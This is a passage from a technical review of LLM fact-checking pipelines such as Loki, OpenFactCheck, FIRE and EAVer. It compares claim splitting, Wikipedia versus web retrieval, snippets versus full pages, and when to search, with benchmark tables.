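| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting text into claims tends to help weak verifiers and hurt strong ones. The effect also depends on the prompt used to split the text. FActScore's prompt produced the most claims, nearly nine per ChatGPT answer compared with about five for the others, and it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by more than seven points. VeriScore's prompt raised the model's accuracy by two points, although the F1 score fell slightly.

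More claims give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every claim in a text is true, and the verifier has a 95% chance of recognising each one as true, independently of the others. If every claim must pass, a text with four claims has a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance of passing. With nine claims, the chance falls to 0.95⁹, or 63%. Hu and colleagues used an average instead of this rule, which reduces the effect.

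They also looked at cases where splitting had made a correct verdict wrong. The splits had left out context, created vague claims, repeated information or changed the meaning. FActScore was especially likely to split text too finely, while VeriScore tended to omit context. When GPT-4o flagged these errors and the model revised its claims, balanced accuracy with FActScore's prompt on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. Much of the loss therefore came from splitting errors that a model could fix.

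*MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced one of these verifiers, reported that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised models. Splitting also took two to four times as long and cost correspondingly more. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise found that the verifiers it tested did not perform best on the smallest possible claims. It introduced DyDecomp, which uses the verifier's confidence to learn when to split.

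Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a small Llama model to do the splitting itself. They rewarded it for producing claims that led the verifier to the right verdict and that met a list of quality criteria. Averaged over six test settings, it reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 71.8%:

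| Method | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8% |

Splitting too little can be as harmful as splitting too much. On long Copilot answers, DyDecomp correctly classified 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The model that Magomere and colleagues trained correctly classified 61% and 50%, more balanced but still not much better than guessing. Their main comparison does not include unsplit texts, so it shows which splitting method works best but not whether splitting is worthwhile.

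Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with verifying claims without splitting them, using short, complex claims with the evidence supplied. Verifying each claim whole gave the best overall F1 score with both models in the main comparison. It scored 86.2% against TriQua's 85.9% with the larger model, and 87.6% against 83.5% with the smaller one. TriQua was often too strict because it rejected a whole claim if any part was rejected.

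*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only some sentences. It maps the links between the people, places and things in a sentence, then verifies the sentence whole if the map is simple and checks the links separately if it is not. On 2,468 sentences that both methods could judge, ElementCheck separated supported sentences from the rest about as well as VeriScore, with a balanced accuracy of 73.8% against 74.4%. When the methods also had to distinguish false sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck did better, scoring 57.1% against VeriScore's 51.8%.

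The map itself contributed little to this. Choosing the same share of sentences at random lowered balanced accuracy by less than one point. Rewriting the doubtful parts of a sentence and searching again helped much more, raising balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5% in a version without the map.

Checking an answer claim by claim also cannot show what the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked language models to compare answers with a reference text, either claim by claim or as a whole. On questions where half of the required answer was often missing, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, judging claim by claim was at least as accurate with all four models and significantly more accurate with two. TruthfulQA is closer to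 what Loki and OpenFactCheck do, because they look for false statements rather than omissions.

In many of these tests, the verifier was given the evidence. A real checker has to find it, and smaller claims can make searches more precise. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verdicts only when each small claim came with its own evidence. Giving each small claim the evidence for the original claim did not help, and it made the results worse on some data. Loki and OpenFactCheck's ResponseEval search for evidence on each claim separately, so whether they benefit from splitting depends on how good their searches are.

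## Searching for evidence with a fixed plan

Loki and OpenFactCheck's ResponseEval finish searching before they judge a claim. Unlike FIRE, they cannot search again if the evidence is insufficient, so the planned searches have to find enough the first time.

### How Loki searches

Loki searches Google with three queries for each claim, consisting mainly of keywords. If Google gives a direct answer, such as a height for "Eiffel Tower height", Loki keeps that answer as its main evidence. Otherwise, it keeps the top five results and extracts their snippets.

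Li and colleagues avoid searching with the claim itself because a false claim can skew the results. For "The Eiffel Tower is 450 metres tall", a search engine might favour pages that contain "450 metres", including articles about other towers and pages with the same error. The query "Eiffel Tower height in metres" avoids this because it doesn't include a height. This reasoning is plausible, but Li and colleagues don't report testing it. Wang and colleagues, in their outline code for OpenFactCheck, pass the claim unchanged to the search service.

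Loki can also rank the snippets with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. The snippet "The tower is 330 metres tall" contradicts the claim that the tower is 450 metres tall, while "Tickets are available online" does neither. Loki puts snippets that support or contradict the claim first. This favours relevant snippets, whether or not they are reliable. A page that repeats the false height supports the claim, so it can rank as high as a page with the correct height.

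In their tests, Li and colleagues counted an average of 4.2 searches for Loki and 3.5 for FacTool. They do not explain why Loki's average exceeds three. They attribute Loki's better accuracy to the additional searches and evidence, but the two systems also differ in other ways, including their prompts.

### OpenFactCheck's retrievers

Wang and colleagues describe two main retrievers for OpenFactCheck. One searches an offline copy of Wikipedia with BM25, and the other searches the web through Serper or SerpAPI.

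BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words and to words that a passage repeats, and adjusting for the passage's length. Because it compares only words, it can miss a passage that states the same fact differently.

Searching an offline copy of Wikipedia incurs no search fees, and the same query always returns the same passages until someone updates the copy. The web covers far more subjects. Li and colleagues say that SerpAPI, which costs more than Serper, finds better documents and so significantly improves Factcheck-GPT's accuracy. But they did not test both services with the same checker, so the size of the effect is unknown.

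### Wikipedia or the web

Wang and colleagues compared FActScore, which searched Wikipedia with BM25, with FacTool, which searched the web through Serper. They ran both with the same verifier models on three sets of human-labelled claims: Factcheck-Bench, FacTool-QA and FELM-WK. The last two contain general-knowledge claims from ChatGPT's answers.

| Test set | Verifier model | False-class F1, Wikipedia | False-class F1, web | True-class F1, Wikipedia | True-class F1, web |
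|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-Bench | GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Factcheck-Bench | LLaMA 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| FacTool-QA | GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| FacTool-QA | LLaMA 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| FELM-WK | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| FELM-WK | LLaMA 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

FacTool had a higher F1 for false claims than FActScore in all six comparisons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its use of the web, which offers more useful evidence on a wide range of subjects. But the two systems also use different prompts and search methods, so the web alone may not explain the difference.

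The scores for true claims suggest that the tendency to label claims false also changed. With LLaMA 3 on FacTool-QA, FacTool caught 91% of the false claims, against 52% for FActScore, but it recognised only 38% of the true ones, against 68%. It labelled most claims false. On FELM-WK, a dummy that labels every claim false has a false-class F1 of 0.43, so FacTool's scores of 0.43 and 0.44 there are little or no better.

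A fairer test would change the source and keep the verifier and its prompt. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) came close to this. They generated biographies with a small Llama model and with five versions of it trained using methods meant to improve factuality. They used one verifier to check the same claims twice, first against ten web search results and then against passages that BM25 selected from the person's Wikipedia article.

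For the original Llama model, the average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 with the web to 5.5 with Wikipedia, and factual precision fell from 35% to 14%. Across the models that wrote long answers, Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. Two of the trained versions also moved from below the original model to above it in the ranking.

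The test probably understates how many claims Wikipedia can support, because Amatya and colleagues searched only one article per person. Support for a claim may be in another article, as with Zamfir Arbore and the newspaper *Românul*. Still, a checker that treats missing support as a sign of falsehood will reject many more true claims if its source is small.

A checker can also use both Wikipedia and Google. *BAFE*, the method in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), tries Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia does not support. In the biographies that Amatya and colleagues tested, a checker using this order would rarely have accepted a claim that the web did not support.

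### Claims that need several searches

Some claims are hard to check with queries written in advance. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, give the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three facts: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The claim does not mention Alder, so a tool can search for the third fact only after finding the second. Loki can approach the claim from different angles with its three queries, but it cannot use the results of one query to write another.

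Finding evidence also gets harder as the collection grows. Pavlíček and colleagues tested 293 claims with a single search that combined BM25 with matching by meaning. In small collections that contained only evidence chosen by annotators, the search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. When they searched about twenty million Wikipedia passages or large archives of web pages instead, verdicts on the same claims were 17 to 29 percentage points less accurate.

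The system also made errors when its search succeeded. With the small collections, it wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims, although the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them.

### Snippets and full pages

Loki's verifier works from snippets, which are often incomplete sentences. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *FaStfact* that snippets averaged about 24 words, while the full web pages they collected averaged 7,054. If Loki keeps five results for each of its three queries, the verifier gets about 360 words of evidence on a claim. A snippet may stop just before the relevant date or number, and Wan and colleagues argue that such gaps often lead to inconclusive verdicts even when the web has an answer.

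Their checker downloads the full pages, cuts them into passages and uses BM25 to choose the passages most relevant to the claim. On 400 long answers, its average factuality score was 0.780, close to the 0.792 based on human labels. VeriScore, which uses snippets, scored the same answers at 0.899, and SAFE scored them at 0.960.

FaStfact also extracts claims differently and lets the model judge easy ones from memory, so its better match may not come from using full pages. The checkers that used snippets scored the answers too high. If the main problem were that snippets left true claims without support, their scores should have been too low.

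In the ElementCheck study, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of evidence type more directly, using sentences from FaStfact's benchmark and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The table shows balanced accuracy with a single check and with the second search for doubtful parts of a sentence.

| Evidence | Single check | With a second search |
|---|---|---|
| Ten snippets | 55.3% | 70.5% |
| Twenty snippets | 53.9% | 67.0% |
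| Passages from five full pages | 51.1% | 65.6% |

The verifier did worse with full pages than with snippets, and doubling the number of snippets did not help. With ten snippets and a single check, it identified 16% of the unsupported sentences, but with passages from full pages it identified only 9%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the longer evidence contained more irrelevant material, which made the verifier less accurate. The comparison is imperfect because the full-page version used five search results instead of ten.

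Giving a model a full page can help a great deal if it is the right one. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on outdated claims about the clubs of 50 athletes who had recently moved. When the Gemma model had to find the evidence in a list of search results, it accepted 14 of the 50 claims and never opened a page. When the prompt included the athlete's current Wikipedia page, it accepted none. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved less, from 16 wrong acceptances out of 49 to 8.

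In this test, the researchers had already chosen the right page. A real checker has to find the page and then pick out the relevant passage, so downloading more text helps only if both steps work. A snippet may be enough for a simple fact such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, but only 8% of the drug-label changes that Walters and colleagues studied appeared in the snippets.

### Pages that are wrong or out of date

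More searches do not help if the pages repeat the same error. Three queries about a popular myth may return several articles that copied it from one another. OpenFactCheck's outline code includes a verifier that takes a majority vote among the passages, so the copies could outweigh a single correction. Wang and colleagues suggest that searches tend to return invalid evidence for false claims, and that this may be why false claims are harder for checkers to judge than true ones. They did not measure how often searches return such evidence.

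Old pages cause a similar problem, because they may have been right when written. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March, but the model said yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own website. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results.

The study covered 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. For the athletes, the search snippets contained the new club in 72% of cases and the old one in 70%, so a verifier would often receive both. Across all subjects, models gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they had opened no page and 1.3% of the time when they cited a page they had opened. In sports, the figures for the open models were 20.2% and 2.1%.

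The models chose whether to open a page, so these differences don't prove that opening one prevented the errors. The test with the Wikipedia pages is better evidence of that. Loki's verifier cannot choose whether to open a page, and Li and colleagues do not describe any step that favours recent results.

Gold labels can also go out of date. FacTool-QA includes the claim that Jack Dorsey is the CEO of Twitter, which is labelled "false" but was true until he stepped down in November 2021. If a fact changes after the labelling, a checker that finds current evidence loses points for a correct verdict. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared search results with the gold answers to time-sensitive questions and concluded that the results were generally a reliable guide to current facts. When the two disagree, the gold answer may therefore be out of date.

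### Search results that change

The same query can return different pages from one month to the next. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated searches for questions from the TriviaQA and HotpotQA datasets after about three months. It measured the overlap between the old and new top three results as the number of pages in both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two. Lists that share two pages have an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA.

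*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found a similar overlap of 45% for ordinary web searches repeated about two months apart. Repeating the 2024 tests of Loki or OpenFactCheck today would therefore give the verifier different evidence, even with the same claims, model and prompts.

Verdicts may change less than the pages do, since a new page can contain the same fact. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, settings tuned on the old search results still kept the error rate below its target when applied to the new ones. This is reassuring for average scores, but the verdict on a particular claim can change.

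Results also depend on the search provider and the user's location. *VistaHop* (2026), a Serper-based test for search agents, therefore records the provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results. With such a record, researchers can at least see whether two checkers had the same evidence.

Another solution is to save the pages. The dataset in *VeriFact* (2025) includes complete web pages, so researchers can test different verifiers on the same evidence even after the originals change or disappear. But saved pages go out of date, and a small collection can make searching look easier than it is, as it did in the tests by Pavlíček and colleagues.

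## FIRE's choice between a verdict and another search

In each round, FIRE's language model decides whether to search, so the searches aren't planned in advance. The only fixed number is N, the maximum number of searches per claim.

### The loop step by step

Xie and colleagues define the method in three equations, which amount to the following procedure for a claim *c*:

```
E ← empty                  evidence
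n ← 0                      searches so far
while n < N:
    reply ← f(c, E, k)
    if reply is a verdict:
        return reply
    e ← Search(reply)      the reply is a query
    E ← E ∪ e
    n ← n + 1
return f′(c, E, k)         forced verdict
```

The function *f* is one call to the language model. The prompt contains the claim *c* and the evidence *E* as text, while *k*, the model's parametric knowledge, stays the same in every round. Since *E* starts empty, the first reply depends only on *c* and *k*.

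Search returns Google's snippets as a single string. The program never removes anything it has added to *E*, so a misleading snippet stays in the prompt until the end.

The forced verdict comes from f′, a second prompt without the option to search. Checking a claim takes between one model call with no searches and N + 1 model calls with N searches. Xie and colleagues do not give a value for N.

Here is how the claim "The Eiffel Tower is 450 metres tall" might go through the loop with N set to 3:

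1. *E* is empty. The model is unsure of the height and returns the query "Eiffel Tower height in metres".
2. The program runs the search and adds the snippets to *E*. One of them gives the height as 330 metres.
3. The model receives the claim again with the snippets and returns "false". The loop ends after two model calls and one search.

If three searches returned only ticket prices and opening hours, f′ would force a verdict anyway, and the model would have to rely on its memory or guess.

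SAFE runs a fixed number of searches, so it cannot stop early when it has enough evidence. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts up to 13 calls per claim for SAFE: two model calls to prepare the claim, five to write queries, five Google searches and one model call for the verdict. In the example, SAFE would run four more searches after finding the height. With N set to 5, FIRE would need at most six model calls and five searches, and often far fewer.

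### What "confident" means

FIRE gives a verdict if the model judges itself confident enough, and the program does not measure confidence. Xie and colleagues instruct the model to reason step by step and give a final answer if the evidence in the prompt lets it decide "confidently". Otherwise, the model should write one Google query for information missing from the evidence. The model reasons, judges its confidence and writes the verdict or query in a single reply.

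*The cost of truth* (2025), MBZUAI's article about FIRE, describes a confidence threshold above which the system stops searching. The published prompt contains no such threshold and no request for a probability, so a developer cannot, for example, set FIRE to search whenever the model is less than 95% sure. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a separate step for estimating confidence would be more flexible and easier to interpret.

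The prompt also mentions only the evidence supplied, not the model's own knowledge. A model that followed it literally would search at least once for every claim, because the evidence is empty at the start, but some models often answer from memory. FIRE's low search costs therefore depend partly on how literally a model follows the prompt, and a newer model could behave differently.

The nine models that Xie and colleagues tested on Factcheck-Bench differed widely in how often they searched. The table estimates searches per claim from the total search cost, using the paper's price of $0.00105 per search.

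| Model | Searches per claim | False claims caught | False-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 74% | 0.67 |
| o1-preview | 1.2 | 75% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.3 | 73% | 0.64 |
| o1-mini | 1.7 | 71% | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.8 | 66% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.2 | 79% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 79% | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5 | 85% | 0.69 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 72% | 0.57 |

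How often a model searches is a poor guide to how accurate its verdicts are. GPT-4o-mini searched least and had about the same F1 as GPT-4o, which searched three times as often. LLaMA searched most and had the second-lowest F1.

A confident mistake is hard for FIRE to correct because the model searches only when its confidence is low. For example, a model trained mostly on older pages might immediately accept the claim "The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall", although a single search could show that a new antenna raised the height to 330 metres in 2022. In their error analysis, Xie and colleagues attribute 16 of 135 wrong verdicts to incorrect parametric knowledge.

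### Attempts to improve the decision

In early tests, Xie and colleagues found that models repeated nearly the same query even when told to look for new information, and were sometimes too strict or overconfident. The researchers tried several remedies with GPT-4o-mini on Factcheck-Bench, which contained 472 true and 159 false claims after they processed it.

| Setting | Searches per claim | True claims recognised | False claims caught | False-class F1 |
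|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.66 | 84% | 74% | 0.67 |
| Stop after 2 similar queries or results | 0.44 | 83% | 77% | 0.68 |
| Same, with diversity prompt | 0.44 | 81% | 76% | 0.65 |
| Stop after 3 | 0.54 | 82% | 77% | 0.67 |
| Stop after 4 | 0.59 | 81% | 76% | 0.65 |
| At least one search | 1.25 | 81% | 78% | 0.67 |
| At least two searches | 1.31 | 79% | 77% | 0.64 |
| Inclusive prompt | 0.63 | 81% | 77% | 0.66 |

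The program detects repetition by comparing consecutive queries, or their results, using Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. It counts two texts as similar if their similarity score is at least 0.9. The search ends after a set number of similar queries or results in a row, called the window. With a window of 2, the query "Eiffel Tower height in metres" followed by "height of the Eiffel Tower in metres" would probably end the search.

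Xie and colleagues chose a window of 2, which cut searches by about a third without lowering F1. The diversity prompt, which asks for more varied queries when the program detects repetition, did not reduce searches further and did not consistently help at any window size.

Forcing FIRE to search at least once nearly doubled the number of searches and left F1 unchanged. With the forced search, GPT-4o-mini caught about six more false claims but wrongly rejected about 14 more true ones. Someone who wants to miss as few false claims as possible might accept this.

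The setting meant to make FIRE search at least twice did not work as intended. The spending implies an average of only 1.3 searches per claim. One possible reason is that each search returns several snippets, which the model may have counted as separate pieces of evidence. The lower F1 in this setting is therefore weak evidence of how actually running a second search affects accuracy.

Xie and colleagues' inclusive prompt asked the model to be open-minded, less strict and not overly confident. Despite these instructions, the model searched slightly less than before and rejected more true claims.

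Most of the differences in F1 are small enough to be due to chance. In Pavlíček and colleagues' tests of search methods, a 9-billion-parameter model judged the same 293 claims twice with identical input and changed 20 of its verdicts. Xie and colleagues also used Factcheck-Bench to choose FIRE's settings, so its best result on that benchmark may be slightly inflated. The differences in the number of searches are much larger and easier to trust.

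### Written reasoning and the number of searches

FIRE normally has the model write out its reasoning before it decides. Xie and colleagues also tested a version that returns only the verdict or query. On BingCheck, a set of claims from answers by Microsoft's search chatbot, GPT-4o-mini judged most claims without searching when it wrote out its reasoning. In the version without written reasoning, it searched at least once for most of them.

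Across BingCheck, FacTool-QA and FELM-WK, removing the reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's search costs from $0.20 to $0.59, but GPT-4o's only from $0.60 to $0.68. Xie and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes models more confident.

Greater confidence is useful only if the reasoning is sound. It seems to have been sound on BingCheck, where removing it lowered GPT-4o-mini's false-class F1 from 0.70 to 0.62, despite the extra searches. On FELM-WK, however, removing it raised F1 from 0.53 to 0.57. GPT-4o's results were also mixed, since its score without reasoning was lower on two test sets and higher on FELM-WK.

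The final prompt, f′, contradicts itself by instructing the model to show its reasoning and then to return only the verdict. If the model follows the last instruction, it gives no written reasoning for claims that have used up all their searches, although FIRE allows it for easier ones.

### Results without any search

Xie and colleagues also tested FIRE with searching switched off, so the model had to judge every claim from memory. The table shows F1 scores for the false class.

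| Test set | True / false claims | GPT-4o, search | GPT-4o, no search | GPT-4o-mini, search | GPT-4o-mini, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool-QA | 177 / 56 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| FELM-WK | 99 / 85 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| BingCheck | 100 / 42 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

On FacTool-QA, GPT-4o caught about 40 of the 56 false claims with search and only 30 without it. On the other two sets, it did slightly better without search, but the differences come from very few claims. It caught about one more false claim on FELM-WK, and on BingCheck it caught one fewer but raised fewer false alarms.

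One explanation is that search is often unnecessary. Xie and colleagues argue that most atomic claims are fairly simple and that extra search results can add noise. The forced searches on Factcheck-Bench did not raise F1, which fits this explanation.

Another explanation is that the test claims are too well known. Xie and colleagues suggest that FELM-WK and BingCheck consist mostly of common knowledge, while FacTool-QA contains rarer facts, and they call for test sets with more obscure claims. The models hardly searched on FELM-WK, so switching search off removed few searches and cannot show how useful search is.

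GPT-4o-mini's scores are also evidence against omitting search. Its F1 was lower without search on all three sets, although the drop on FELM-WK was probably due more to the changed instructions or chance.

In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of claims. They asked small models for verdicts on nine datasets, first from memory and then with five Google snippets per claim. The table gives ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a checker rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing gives 50.

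| Claims | Llama 3.1 8B, memory | Llama, search | Ministral 8B, memory | Ministral, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC: real-world claims | 62.9 | 74.4 | 63 | 77 |
| X-Fact: real-world claims in 25 languages | 51.9 | 73.3 | 57 | 73 |
| PopQA: popular and obscure subjects | 72.8 | 72.8 | 64 | 76 |
| Wild Hallucinations: rare subjects | 73.8 | 71.0 | 64 | 70 |
| UHead: popular Wikipedia subjects | 72.8 | 72.7 | 67 | 75 |
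| Common Claims: general statements | 74.3 | 73.3 | 72 | 73 |
| Cities: template sentences | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98 | 98 |
| Companies: facts about companies | 89.5 | 89.0 | 88 | 87 |
| CounterFact: template sentences | 75.4 | 74.3 | 75 | 75 |

Search helped both models considerably on the real-world claims in AVeriTeC and X-Fact. Part of the gain on X-Fact may have occurred because models asked to judge from memory often refused to assess claims in languages other than English. Search made almost no difference on simple statements about cities and companies.

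On rare subjects, search helped Ministral on both PopQA and Wild Hallucinations but did not help Llama on either. Whether search is useful therefore depends on more than whether a claim is well known.

Search may also fail to improve a model's score even when the model doesn't already know the answers. On CounterFact, both small models scored about 75 with or without search, while GPT-4.1 scored 90.8 from memory. The small models had room to improve, so the search snippets were either unhelpful or poorly used.

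Both explanations for FIRE's results are partly right. Models can judge many common claims from memory, and the test sets contain many such claims. But the results on FacTool-QA and AVeriTeC show that switching search off would be a mistake. GPT-4.1's scores suggest that larger models need search less often. GPT-4.1 without search beat Llama with search on eight of the nine datasets, but on X-Fact it scored 62.8 against Llama's 73.3.

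### Measuring confidence or training it

Vazhentsev and colleagues also developed INTRA, which estimates whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). INTRA works in three steps:

1. In each of the middle layers, it combines the numbers for all tokens into a weighted average.
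2. A simple classifier converts each average into a probability p that the claim is true.
3. A function q puts the probabilities from the different layers on a common scale, and a weighted sum gives the final score:

score = Σ βₗ · q(pₗ) + b

Here *l* is the layer, and the weights β and the constant b come from training on PopQA claims. The score is separate from anything the model writes, so a program could search only when the score falls within an uncertain range. This would give FIRE the threshold it lacks, but only with models whose internal activity is accessible, which excludes GPT-4o through OpenAI's ordinary service.

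With Llama, INTRA's average ROC-AUC was 77.7, the same as prompting the model with search results. Search did better with Ministral (78.2 against 72.8) and Phi-4-mini (76.5 against 69.5). INTRA was also weakest on the datasets where search helps most, scoring 66.7 on AVeriTeC and 57.1 on X-Fact with Llama, so it would probably be a poor guide to when such claims need a search.

Zheng and colleagues train the model to decide when to search. Their system, EAVer, splits a whole answer into claims and labels its confidence in each one high, medium or low. It then groups claims about the same subject. If every claim in a group is labelled high, it gives verdicts without searching. Otherwise, it searches, writes a short note on the evidence and uses that to judge the group.

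Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 1,447 example checks in the training data. It had access to the correct labels but had to justify its verdicts from common knowledge or search results. Zheng and colleagues told it to reserve high confidence for facts it could recall specifically. The smaller model trained on these examples may therefore copy Claude's confidence about facts that the smaller model has not learned.

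EAVer's confidence labels are only partly reliable. Its final verdicts were right for 85.1% of high-confidence claims, 67.3% of medium-confidence claims and 80.4% of low-confidence claims. Zheng and colleagues suggest that low-confidence claims often contain unusual names or technical terms, which make searches more precise. Medium-confidence claims can look familiar but depend on a small detail. For example, Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize in 1922, so a page about the prize may mention both years.

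Still, skipping some searches was useful. On FaStFact-Bench, the human-labelled answers from Wan and colleagues' study, the average rose from 4.1 to 7.7 searches per answer without skipping, and macro-F1 fell from 74.1% to 72.2%. More searching did not make the verdicts more accurate in FIRE's tests either.

Zheng and colleagues also compared EAVer with FIRE and SAFE. EAVer used a trained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, while the other two used GPT-4.1. The search counts are averages over FaStFact-Bench and a second test set.

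| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | False or unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1% | 35.9% |

EAVer's advantage in searches comes largely from handling related claims together, whereas FIRE starts again with each claim. The accuracy figures are less comparable, because the systems split the answers into claims differently and each was scored only on its claims that matched human-labelled ones. On the second test set, FIRE and SAFE have almost identical scores on every measure, which is unlikely for two different checkers and may be a reporting error.

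### When a second search helps

Pavlíček and colleagues studied what happens after the first search. They compared a single search with three more flexible methods, using the same 9B model:

- A gate searches once, asks the model whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, searches for the missing fact. It can run up to three rounds.
- A question ledger writes up to three questions about the claim, searches for answers and follows up on any that remain open.
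- A tool agent chooses its own searches and decides which passages to read, with a limit of six searches.

The gate is most similar to FIRE, but unlike FIRE it always searches at least once and leaves the verdict to a separate step. The comparison therefore tests FIRE's later searches but not its option to answer from memory.

With the small collections, the first search almost always found everything, so the flexible methods could offer no advantage. The table shows accuracy with the large collections, which were Wikipedia for the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims and archived web pages for AVeriTeC. FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia sentences, and FEVER 2.0 adds claims designed to mislead checkers.

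| Method | Model calls per claim | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1.0–1.1 | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Single search, repeated run | about the same | 66.0% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Gate | 2.3–2.7 | 65.0% | 55.9% | 34.0% |
| Question ledger | about 4.6 | 63.0% | 57.0% | 37.0% |
| Tool agent | 7.7–10.9 | 66.0% | 51.6% | 42.0% |

No method was clearly more accurate than a single search. Repeating the single search changed its accuracy by two to five percentage points, about as much as switching to another method did. In a later run with less random variation, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong, raising accuracy by one to four points per dataset. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the tool agent was right 54.2% of the time and the single search 55.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

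More searching could have helped, because the single search missed some of the necessary evidence for 19 of the FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims, even though the collection contained all of it. But follow-up searches by the gate and the ledger completed the evidence for no more than three claims in either dataset. The tool agent often got stuck, and 71 of its 293 investigations ended because it repeated an action.

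These results suggest that noticing a gap in the evidence is easier than writing a query that fills it. FIRE's rule against similar queries saves money when the model repeats itself, but does not help the model find a better query. Pavlíček and colleagues tested these search methods with only one fairly small model, and a larger one might write better follow-up queries.

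## From evidence to verdicts and scores

Once a checker has its evidence, it has to label the claim, even if the sources disagree or none of them mentions the fact. Loki shows these problems to the user, while FIRE labels every claim true or false. OpenFactCheck passes on the chosen verifier's label. The labels are then combined into a score for a text or, in OpenFactCheck's LLMEval module, for a language model.

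### Loki's scores and display

Loki labels each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant to it, and gives each claim a factuality score between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues do not give a formula for this score in their paper. One simple possibility is the number of supporting pieces divided by the number that support or refute the claim.

Loki's results page has four levels of detail, from the credibility score for the whole text down to each piece of evidence. It shows the number of claims in each category beside the score and adds background information to the evidence on each claim.

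The credibility score depends on how many claims are well supported, conflicting or controversial, but Li and colleagues do not explain how controversial claims affect it. Suppose a text has seven well-supported claims, one conflicting claim and two controversial ones. Its score is 70% if all ten claims count and 88% if the controversial ones do not. Looking at the counts as well as the percentage therefore gives a user a better idea of how reliable the text is.

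### One claim with mixed or missing evidence

Suppose a search for the true claim "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall" returns ten passages. Three give the height as 330 metres, two older ones give 324 metres, and five are about tickets. In a second case, all ten passages are about tickets. The table shows how each treatment would probably work, using the simple formula above for Loki's score.

| Treatment | Three for, two against, five irrelevant | Ten irrelevant |
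|---|---|---|
| Loki, display for users | Shows the evidence on both sides | Shows no evidence for or against |
| Loki, accuracy test | Score of 3/5 = 0.6, so "false" | Score unknown, but must become true or false |
| OpenFactCheck, majority vote | "Not enough evidence" | "Not enough evidence" |
| OpenFactCheck, language model | True or false | True or false, from memory |
| FIRE | True or false, perhaps after more searches | True or false, probably after more searches |

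Loki's display is the most useful here because a user can open the sources, see that the pages with the lower figure are older, and conclude that the claim is true.

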